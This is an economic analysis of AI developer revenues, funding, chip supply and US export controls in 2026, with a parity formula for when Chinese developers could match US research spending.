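How much revenue would US developers have to lose before developers elsewhere could match their research spending? The model below is this reference's own illustration. It has five quantities:

- B_U is the yearly budget of the US developers.
- B_N is the yearly budget of the non-US developers.
- x is the yearly revenue that the US developers lose.
- d is the diversion share, the fraction of x that reaches the non-US developers.
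- m is the effective research compute that a non-US dollar buys, relative to a US dollar. Chip prices, efficiency and the share of the budget that goes to research all affect it.

After the loss, the US developers have B_U − x. The non-US developers have B_N + d·x, which is worth m times that amount in US dollars of research. The two sides are level when

m(B_N + d·x) = B_U − x

and solving for x gives

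x = (B_U − m·B_N) / (1 + m·d)

The numerator is today's gap, and the denominator, 1 + m·d, is how much the gap narrows for each dollar the US side loses. The loss itself narrows the gap by one dollar, and the part of that dollar that now funds research elsewhere narrows it by another m·d.

In August 2026, revenue run rates were $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together and about $3.4 billion for Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together. These figures can serve as proxies for the budgets. With m and d both equal to 1, x is (105 − 3.4) / 2, or about $51 billion. The US developers would have to lose nearly half their revenue to the three Chinese companies, which would leave each side with about $54 billion. The table gives x for other values of m and d.

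| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 (all lost revenue reaches non-US developers) | $69 billion | $51 billion | $24 billion |
| d = 0.5 | $83 billion | $68 billion | $38 billion |
| d = 0.1 | $98 billion | $92 billion | $73 billion |

When d is small, almost all the narrowing comes from the decline on the US side. At d = 0.1 and m = 1, the US developers would lose $92 billion and the Chinese developers would gain only $9 billion, leaving the two sides level at about $13 billion each. Their spending would then be equal, but far below what the leaders spend now.

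The value of m matters just as much. If m were 31, the Chinese companies would be level without taking any customers, since 31 × 3.4 is about 105. Serving costs lower m. If the only difference between the two sides were that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs and MiniMax keeps 18, m would be about 0.21 and x about $86 billion. Better methods or distillation could still raise m well above that.

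Parity needs only one non-US developer to match the frontier, so comparing single companies fits the question better. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, and MiniMax's was $0.8 billion in August, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). With d = 1, x is about $32 billion for m = 1, $16 billion for m = 3 and $43 billion for m = 0.5. The choice of follower hardly matters, because all the candidates are small next to Anthropic. With m = 1, a follower with $2 billion of revenue would need $31.5 billion instead of $32.1 billion.

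Whether the customers all go to the same developer matters much more. In this version, d includes only the revenue that reaches the one follower. If Anthropic's former customers spread evenly over three Chinese developers, d is a third for each, and x rises from $32 billion to $48 billion.

The run rates are rough. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own cut, so the $105 billion combines figures calculated in two different ways. The totals also leave out Google, Alibaba and ByteDance, which can pay for AI from their other businesses. OpenAI's run rate had also risen from just over $40 billion in August to about $50 billion by October, which adds roughly $5 billion to x in the basic case.

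### Capital, chips and time

Outside capital, which the formula leaves out, can be larger than revenue. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Its founders sold about 24 million of these, and the company placed another $26 billion of shares privately with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic therefore raised about $118 billion before fees, more than the two American companies' combined August run rates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is more than its August run rate. MiniMax raised HK$16 billion, or about $2 billion, in July, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*.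 That was 17 times its revenue for the previous six months.

Suppose Anthropic and MiniMax each spend this new money evenly over two years. With m = d = 1, x rises from $32 billion to $61 billion, which is almost all of Anthropic's revenue. However, investors gave Anthropic that money because its revenue was growing. If it lost half its customers, it would probably raise less in future, and a competitor that gained them would raise more. A lost dollar of revenue could therefore narrow the gap by more than the formula implies.

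The leaders also keep what they learned and bought in earlier years. Some of the research behind GPT-5, for instance, should help with GPT-6. Suppose research loses a third of its value each year as methods go out of date. If leaders and followers spend the same amount from now on, two-thirds of the original gap in accumulated research remains after one year and 30% after three. Followers who can learn the leaders' methods without paying for them would close the gap faster.

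New revenue does even less to increase training if the developer can't buy more chips. For example, a developer might have 100 chips, with 30 serving customers and 70 doing research. If its customers double and it can't get more chips, it has to raise prices, turn customers away, or move 30 chips from research to serving. Moving the chips would let it earn more money but leave only 40 for research.

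In the US, by contrast, a loss of revenue might increase the research compute of the leader, Anthropic, in the first year. Anthropic runs all its compute as a single pool and owes minimum payments on several of its largest contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. If it suddenly lost customers, it could move the chips that had served them to research for as long as its cash lasted. Later, it would have less money for new contracts.

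Sudden growth is expensive even where chips are available. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and this spending was the main reason it went from an operating profit to a loss. A Chinese developer that suddenly gained many former Claude users would face similar costs if it had to rent capacity at short notice.

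The developer would then have to turn the compute into a model, first running experiments and then doing a final training run that may take several more months. Frontier training runs have lengthened by about 40% a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, and could reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs would not make economic sense. Meanwhile, the leaders' budgets keep growing. If both sides' budgets double before the new model is ready, x also doubles, from $51 billion to $102 billion in the basic case.

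## What each side earns and can raise

Revenue at China's AI start-ups grew faster in 2026 than revenue at Anthropic or OpenAI, but the gap in dollars widened. Z.ai's run rate rose about 22-fold, from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a summary of Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Anthropic's rose about sevenfold, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July, as You and Bye report. That was an increase of $56 billion, compared with $1.5 billion for Z.ai.

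### Revenue since the summer

Moonshot's run rate was $200 million in April and $300 million in June, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot told investors that its run rate passed $1 billion in August and that it expects $2 billion by year-end, according to people familiar with the matter in a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Z.ai gave investors a newer figure of $1.8 billion in mid-September, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026).

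Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month (Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026)). That increase is nearly as much as the six leading Chinese developers together earn from AI in a year.

| Developer | Earlier figure | Latest run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9 billion (end of 2025) | $81 billion (31 October 2026) |
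| OpenAI | $13 billion (August 2025) | About $50 billion (October 2026) |
| ByteDance | $0.2 billion (revenue for all of 2025) | $4 billion (July 2026) |
| Alibaba | | $2.4 billion (August 2026) |
| Z.ai | $0.07 billion (January 2026) | $1.8 billion (September 2026) |
| Moonshot | $0.2 billion (April 2026) | Just over $1 billion (August 2026) |
| DeepSeek | | $0.5 billion to $1 billion (summer 2026) |
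| MiniMax | | $0.8 billion (August 2026) |

*How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, an October 2026 Epoch AI report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho, puts the six Chinese companies' AI revenue at $11 billion, about 10% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined total. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax accounted for $3.4 billion in August, or about 3% of the two US companies' total. The rest comes from ByteDance ($4 billion), Alibaba ($2.4 billion), DeepSeek (about $1 billion) and Z.ai's growth in the following weeks. More than half of the Chinese total therefore belongs to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses are not AI. Rhodium Group's total is almost the same, at $10.7 billion, though it includes the video company Kuaishou and gives DeepSeek only half as much revenue.

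The American figures behind the 10% are already out of date. With Anthropic at $81 billion and OpenAI at about $50 billion, the Chinese companies would have needed $13 billion by October to stay at 10%. They may have reached that, but EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* still used the summer figures in November.

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, records the full price of sales made through cloud providers as revenue, which inflates the American total somewhat. Anthropic also shares revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft part of its revenue until 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. Correcting for these factors would raise the Chinese share slightly, but far too little to change the overall comparison.

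### Why heavy use brings little income

Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 per task, compared with $1 to $2 for the top GPT models and $2 to $4 for Claude, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many models, Chinese models process 46.4% of all tokens and American ones 35.7%. Anthropic has 14.8% of the tokens but more than half of the spending, by Exame's figures, so its average token brings in nearly six times as much as the average token from everyone else. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how popular Chinese models are overall, since its users can switch models easily and many large companies buy directly from the developer.

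Low prices partly reflect weaker models. Moonshot priced K3 roughly in line with Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, well above most Chinese competitors' prices, and its run rate still more than tripled in two months. A Chinese developer can apparently charge more once its model is good enough, though Moonshot hasn't yet shown that it can do so for long.

Consumers in China rarely pay for chatbots. AI Frontiers' *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* attributes this partly to lower incomes and to people not being used to subscribing to software. According to the article, ByteDance has offered Doubao free since its launch and earns money from programmers and its other products instead. Chinese companies also spend far less on software than American ones do.

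张 gives Wu and Ho's figures in detail in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen app 170 million and DeepSeek 130 million. MiniMax's consumer apps averaged 27.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, and about 6% of those users paid. About 5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid in 2025, but ChatGPT charges more. A standard subscription to MiniMax's Hailuo video generator starts at about 55 yuan ($8) and one to Z.ai's chatbot costs about 79 yuan ($12), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. MiniMax's gross margin was 4.7% on its apps, compared with 69.4% on sales to programmers and businesses. Advertising in Talkie, MiniMax's companion app, produced about a fifth of the company's revenue.

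Developers that publish their models' weights lose much of their remaining revenue to other companies that host the models. Z.ai put GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August and published the weights the same day. Other companies were selling access to it within hours. There were 12 of them a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. In those 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. Use of the model grew by 17%, but the number of tokens Z.ai processed each day fell by 70%. DeepSeek fares even worse, receiving only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

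DeepSeek gets little revenue when customers use its model through other companies, but this arrangement helps it when chips are scarce. Those customers occupy the other companies' chips, so DeepSeek can keep most of its own for research. According to 张, DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training, and its gross margin on direct sales of its V4 models is an estimated 70 to 80%. Z.ai's margin on direct sales of its models was only 24.6% in the first half of 2026.

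Z.ai used to rely on custom projects, installing models on the machines of government bodies, state companies and banks. These projects brought in 73.7% of its revenue in 2025, at a margin of about 49%. But the business could not grow quickly, and because each project needs its own delivery and maintenance, costs rise almost as fast as sales. Z.ai has deliberately moved away from these projects, which made up 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The business replacing them is growing very quickly but earns less per sale, which explains part of the fall in Z.ai's overall margin.

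### Charging the companies that host open models

Moonshot has tried to keep its weights open and still collect money from other companies that host its models. It published K3's weights on 27 July under a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets people use software with almost no conditions. Under Moonshot's version, a company that sells access to K3 must sign a separate commercial agreement if its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a revenue share of up to 30%.

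A fee of that size could more than quadruple a developer's share of what customers spend on its model. If a developer that receives 8%, as DeepSeek does, also collected 30% of the remaining 92%, its share would rise to about 36%, and it would need no additional chips to earn the extra revenue. In practice it would get less, since small hosts pay nothing and large ones can bargain.

Moonshot's terms would be hard to enforce. US copyright law generally requires a human author, and model weights are produced by an automated training process, so a court might decide that copyright doesn't protect them. Moonshot would also have trouble finding out who sells access to K3 and how much they earn. Large cloud companies still have reason to sign, because they want good relations with developers whose next model they hope to sell. Amazon added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its Bedrock service in October and will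 share revenue with Z.ai, on terms that neither company has disclosed.

Alibaba and ByteDance need such fees less, because AI also brings them business that the table above leaves out. Programmers who adopt Qwen often rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 45% on a year earlier. ByteDance's Seedance model has made short video dramas so cheap to produce that about 128,000 came out in the first quarter of 2026, nearly four times as many as in all of 2025. The producers then buy advertising on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok. This advertising peaked at about 120 million yuan a day, which would come to about $6.5 billion over a full year. That is more than ByteDance's run rate from selling access to its models, though some of those producers would have advertised without AI.

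### What investors provide

Chinese start-ups raised far more money in 2026 than ever before. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) from private investors and share listings, according to 凤凰网.

American developers still raised much more. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March, at a valuation of $852 billion (Global Neighbours). Anthropic's November share sales came to $119.5 billion, including shares its founders sold, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*. The four Chinese companies raised about 11% as much as the two American ones together, which is close to the ratio for revenue. *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) similarly estimates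 that Chinese developers have access to a tenth of the funds. But the Chinese companies relied much more on investors relative to their sales, raising about six times their summer run rates, while OpenAI and Anthropic raised a little over twice theirs.

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion. Fortune (2026) suggests that it needed shares with a market value to keep researchers whom competitors were trying to hire. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in almost $3 billion himself. Tencent, the online retailer JD.com and the battery maker CATL agreed not to sell for five years and received no voting rights, while a state AI fund got voting rights and could sell at any time. By October DeepSeek was close to raising at least another 80 billion yuan ($12 billion), above its original target of 50 billion, according to The Straits Times.

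In June, Moonshot was negotiating its third funding round in six months, after raising about $3.9 billion (The Next Web (2026)). Its valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in its last private round. It plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 and raise up to $5 billion more.

These valuations depend on growth that has not happened yet. Rhodium Group put Moonshot's valuation at 50 times its run rate, Z.ai's at 46 times and DeepSeek's at 163 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. If Moonshot reaches its target run rate of $2 billion, its current valuation would be 25 times that, which looks ordinary for this industry. While investors pay such multiples, a little additional revenue can attract a lot of capital. If Moonshot added $100 million of run rate and kept its multiple of 50, it would be worth $5 billion more, and selling shares worth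 a tenth of that increase would raise $500 million.

The multiples may not last. Z.ai and MiniMax raised just over $1 billion between them when they listed in Hong Kong in January. Z.ai's shares rose 2,000% in under six months, but by late November they had lost more than 85% of their peak value. MiniMax's fell below their issue price. The Financial Times reported in November that China's securities regulator had informally told banks to pause new listings. The Hong Kong market is also small for funding frontier AI. Its initial public offerings across all industries had raised $52.3 billion in 2026 by then, a little over half of what Anthropic raised in its own.

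### Capital spending and the state

Most start-ups rent their compute, so how much they can get depends on what larger companies build. Rhodium Group expects 13 Chinese companies, including the big internet firms, telecoms operators and Huawei, to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. It puts American data-centre investment at around $800 billion.

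Capital Group estimates that capital spending rises from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026 at large American technology companies and from $57 billion to $118 billion at Chinese ones, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The ratio of American to Chinese spending falls slightly, from 7.5 to 6.7, but the gap in dollars nearly doubles, from $368 billion to $673 billion.

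Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan ($19 billion) in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion a year earlier, mostly in cloud computing and data centres (BOFIT (2026)). Tencent's capital spending nearly tripled in the second quarter, to 53 billion yuan by BOFIT's count and 59 billion by Rhodium Group's. Tencent made another 51 billion yuan of advance payments related to AI. ByteDance raised its spending plans more than any other Chinese company. All three can draw on income from advertising, games or online shopping, though the slowdown in Chinese household spending affects those businesses.

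Large technology companies in both China and the US are running short of cash. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left after capital spending in 2025 but were 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026. At Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the same measure fell from $191 billion to $14 billion. The American companies made up the difference with debt, raising a net $163 billion in six months, mainly from long-term bonds. Chinese companies rely on bank loans and share sales, which Rhodium Group thinks makes further expansion depend on investor sentiment in the stock market.

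State money goes mainly to hardware. State funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, but 47% in chips and servers, where banks, most of them state-owned, provide another 14%. Caixin Global (2026) reports that state-backed investors are also the main source of new money for China's venture capital funds. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, doubts that the government will want to finance frontier developers directly, according to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*. The state fund's stake in DeepSeek is an exception, and its favourable terms suggest that the government wanted influence as well as a return.

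Beijing has financed priority industries this way before, including solar panels and electric cars. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* finds signs of a bubble, with money arriving faster than the industry can absorb it. This suggests that a lack of capital is not the industry's main problem.

### Whether money or chips run out first

More money mainly pushes up chip prices if chips are the tighter limit, but if money is, chips should get cheaper or go unsold.

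Tencent offers the clearest evidence that chip supply, rather than money, limited spending. Its capital spending fell during 2025 because it could not get enough chips, even though it and its two large competitors still had plenty of cash. Chinese chip production then rose, and Nvidia's H200 chips became easier to get. In the first half of 2026 the three companies spent 208 billion yuan, more than Rhodium Group had expected at the start of the year.

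Developers describe the same shortage. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January that serving customers used up most of its resources, leaving little for research, according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*. A writer who visited Chinese developers in the spring reached a similar conclusion in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*. On 19 July, within days of K3's release, Moonshot stopped accepting new users (钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？*). That is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a company with unlimited money cannot rent thousands of chips that quickly.

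Prices also suggest that a shortage of chips is holding developers back. Sellers on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, ask almost $3 million for a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, summarising a New York Times article. That is about eight times the American price and five times what they asked in January. Asking prices for one product on one website are weak evidence, but they rose in the same year that investors gave the start-ups about 20 times as much money as before. Such high prices also make it hard to separate the shortage of chips from the limit on capital, because each purchase takes more money.

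Wright told the New York Times that financial limits may prove more decisive than chip shortages in the long run. Chinese AI developers' revenue equals less than 8% of the country's planned AI capital spending for 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI's August revenue run rates alone came to about 13% of American data-centre investment. The Star 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell 43% between late July and late November, which gives Wright's view some support.

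For 2025 and most of 2026, though, the evidence suggests that a shortage of chips held developers back more than a shortage of money. Money became harder to raise in the autumn, but chips became harder to get too, because Nvidia said in November that it would stop exporting chips to China and Washington promised new rules against renting them abroad. Wright's prediction is more likely to come true if Chinese factories produce enough good chips to end the shortage, because developers would then have to find the money to buy them.

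## What export controls do to revenue on each side

The US government's first export controls on an AI model, in June 2026, seem to have shifted very little revenue. A broad and permanent ban could cost American developers about a third of their sales, but Chinese developers would probably gain only a small part of those sales.

### The June order and its reversal

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

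The government was worried about hacking because Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks, according to an Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this justified a recall. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found only a few minor, already known flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release.

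The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without a published rule. Mayer Brown explains that the department relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the requirement to every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

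On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It did not mention Fable 5. The same day, at the government's request but without an export order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public about two weeks later.

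Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, ending the licence requirement for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to his statement in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned gradually. Anthropic still planned to coordinate with the government before giving more foreign partners access to Mythos 5, so the government kept some say over who abroad could use it.

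After the withdrawal, neither model needed an export licence. Under a voluntary procedure from an executive order of 2 June, developers can still give the government 30 days to examine a model's hacking abilities before release. The withdrawal did not settle whether the Commerce Department may treat access to a model as an export, so the department could send another such letter. Anthropic's prospectus lists such government action among the risks to its revenue and reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

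### How rivals and customers responded

Z.ai was the first of several rivals to advertise models that the US government could not switch off. A day after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted its Fugu Ultra as a frontier model without the risk of export controls. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

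Analysts expected the damage to build up slowly. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank doubted that businesses could rely on something a government might switch off, and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute expected customers to worry about future OpenAI and Google models too. Companies might then refuse to sign long contracts with any American developer.

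Anthropic's accounts offer a partial test of that prediction. Revenue that customers had contracted for but Anthropic had not yet earned rose from $10.8 billion on 30 June to $13.8 billion on 30 September, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, so customers were still signing contracts. But this backlog grew 28% while quarterly revenue grew 47%. The difference could reflect a slight shift away from long commitments, or the fact that most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use.

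There were good reasons to expect a small immediate loss. Fable 5 had just been released, and for its first two weeks paying subscribers could use it at no extra charge, probably at a loss to Anthropic. The company was also short of chips. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes the company's filing as saying that demand consistently exceeded its available compute. A developer short of compute can give a lost customer's capacity to another customer who is waiting, so controls reduce its revenue only once no one is waiting.

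### Did any revenue move?

Anthropic took in $4.7 billion between January and March 2026. Its revenue grew to $11.6 billion over the next three months, which included most of the shutdown, and to $17 billion in the third quarter. The third-quarter slowdown has simpler explanations than a delayed reaction to the order, although the timing fits one. Price cuts and discounts worth $600 million reduced growth from about 52% to 47%. thezvi mentions disappointing Claude models, a strong competitor from OpenAI, a possible seasonal dip, and Anthropic's requirement to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days. OpenAI's run rate grew by almost $10 billion between August and October, so some of the business Anthropic missed probably stayed in the United States.

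Chinese developers also grew quickly that summer, but the timing fits the release of Kimi K3 better than the order. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, and its run rate more than tripled between June and August. Z.ai is more likely to have benefited from the order, because it had a new model to sell the day after. But its run rate had been growing fast since January, and there are no published monthly figures that would show a jump in June. Together, the two companies have added little more than $2 billion to their annual run rates since the spring, and the order plainly did not cause all of that growth. Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October alone.

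Chinese models lead American ones by a wide margin on OpenRouter, the marketplace usually cited by people who believe that customers are leaving American models. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens and American models processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The American figure is probably too low, because these country totals appear to include only top-ranked models. In a similar count for October by Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, the five leading Chinese models made up almost the entire Chinese total.

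The Chinese lead also began before the order. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026), a French business site's analysis of a year of OpenRouter data, dates its start to about 19 March. Yicai Global reported an unbroken run of weekly leads beginning around the start of May. The Chinese share kept rising after the order, to nearly two-thirds in July, but DeepSeek had released its cheap V4 models in late April and several other Chinese developers had also released new models.

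Anthropic's share of OpenRouter did not fall between spring and summer, which suggests that the order did not drive its customers away. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had 12.3% of tokens and 46.3% of spending in April. OhmyNews's *오픈AI와 구글의 굴욕* (2026), an article on a Korean news site, puts its July share at 12 to 13% of tokens and more than half of spending. The two estimates may use different methods, so the apparent rise in spending means little, but there is no sign of a collapse.

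Token shares are a poor measure of revenue because prices differ so much. OhmyNews puts the price customers actually pay for a Claude Opus token at about 23 times that of a DeepSeek V4 Flash token. At that ratio, if a customer moves a dollar's worth of work from Opus to V4 Flash and uses the same number of tokens, the American side loses a dollar and spending on DeepSeek's model rises by about four cents.

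OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates the marketplace's own annualised revenue in July at $140 million. It takes a cut of roughly 5%, according to Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*, so its users were spending about $2.8 billion a year on all models together:

spending = $140 million / 0.05 = $2.8 billion

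Anthropic's annualized revenue was then $65 billion. If every customer on OpenRouter had dropped Claude that month, Anthropic would have lost only about 2% of its revenue.

Price explains much of the move to Chinese models, including among American companies that no export control would cut off from American models. OpenRouter's Justin Summerville says Chinese open models are 60 to 90% cheaper, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved millions of dollars. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI costs by making GLM-5.2 and a Kimi model the default for its engineers. Quality matters too. DeepSeek raised its prices significantly in mid-August, but use of its V4.1 Flash model still grew 60% in one week of October.

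Daily use of GLM-5.2 on Vercel, a platform for web developers, did rise about 27-fold in the model's first week, when Fable 5 was unavailable, which is consistent with an exodus. But new models start with almost no use, and Vercel's customers could have been trying this one for its low price.

The June order is a weak test of what a lasting ban would do, because it was short and affected only two new models. A ban on all leading American models would leave customers with far fewer choices.

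### How much revenue is at stake

The amount that US developers could lose, x in the parity formula, depends first on how much they earn abroad. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Slightly more than a third, or about $1.6 billion, came from other countries. The foreign share of consumer use is much higher. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was almost 80% for Claude, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and the American share of that revenue is larger than the American share of consumer use.

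If Anthropic still gets a third of its revenue from abroad, it earns $27 billion a year there at its October run rate of $81 billion. The same share of OpenAI's $50 billion would bring the total for the two companies to about $44 billion. OpenAI's foreign share could well be higher, since ChatGPT has so many consumers worldwide.

x can exceed foreign sales. The June order applied to users by nationality, so it also covered foreign staff of American companies and foreigners who used Claude inside an American company's product. Anthropic may record such sales as American. When it could not tell foreign users from American ones, it lost the American users as well.

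The diversion share, d, is easier to estimate in three parts:

d = s × p × k

Here, s is the share of the lost work that moves to Chinese models, p is the price of doing that work on a Chinese model relative to an American one, and k is the fraction of the customer's payment that reaches the model's developer. Summerville's price range puts p between 0.1 and 0.4. DeepSeek's 8% is a sensible low value for k. A developer that also collected a 30% fee from other hosts would receive about 36%, and one that sold everything directly would receive 100%.

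Distrust of Chinese companies lowers s, because some customers will not use a Chinese model. It also lowers k, because many others will use one only on another company's servers. Fireworks, an American hosting company, offers Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data. Microsoft was considering offering DeepSeek V4 on its own cloud in a similar way. These services make Chinese models acceptable to cautious buyers, but much of the payment then goes to American hosts.

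The US government can further reduce Chinese developers' revenue. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported. The accusation gave companies with American customers or regulators another reason to hesitate before using these developers' models, though it did not ban anyone from doing so.

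China's own export controls may also limit its developers' foreign revenue. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign bank could therefore still send its questions to servers in China. A cautious bank would prefer to run a closed Chinese model in its own data centre, but the developer might need a licence for that. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable, so the effect on d may be slight. But the proposal weakens Z.ai's June sales pitch, because customers who fear being cut off by Washington now have to consider the same risk from Beijing.

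The table combines these estimates. In the low case, a ban on only the newest models costs US developers a tenth of their foreign revenue, and a quarter of the lost work moves to Chinese models. In the middle case, US developers lose half their foreign revenue, and half of the lost work moves to Chinese models. In the high case, they lose all of it, and Chinese developers sell directly to all of those customers at the top of the price range. The American budget, B_U, is $131 billion. The Chinese budget, B_N, is $11 billion, which is the six leading developers' AI revenue at summer run rates.

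| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue that US developers lose (x) | $4 billion | $22 billion | $44 billion |
| Share of work that moves to Chinese models (s) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Relative price (p) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Developer's share of the payment (k) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Diversion share (d) | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.4 |
| Chinese developers' gain (d·x) | $9 million | $1 billion | $17 billion |
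| Loss needed for equal budgets, with m = 1 | $120 billion | $115 billion | $86 billion |

In all three cases, the loss is well short of what spending parity requires. Even if Chinese developers collected all $44 billion, they would have about $55 billion and the American developers $87 billion.

Chinese developers could still draw level if they got more research out of each dollar. Rearranging the formula gives the value of m at which the two sides are equal:

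m = (B_U − x) / (B_N + d·x)

The required m is about 12 with no controls, 11.5 in the low case, 9.1 in the middle case and 3.1 in the high case. A total loss of foreign customers would therefore make catching up on revenue much easier. The middle case would make only a modest difference, and most of that would come from shrinking American budgets.

The result is similar for individual companies. Anthropic's revenue is 45 times Z.ai's. In the high case, that ratio would drop to about four if Z.ai won every customer that Anthropic lost, and to 15 if those customers split evenly among six Chinese developers.

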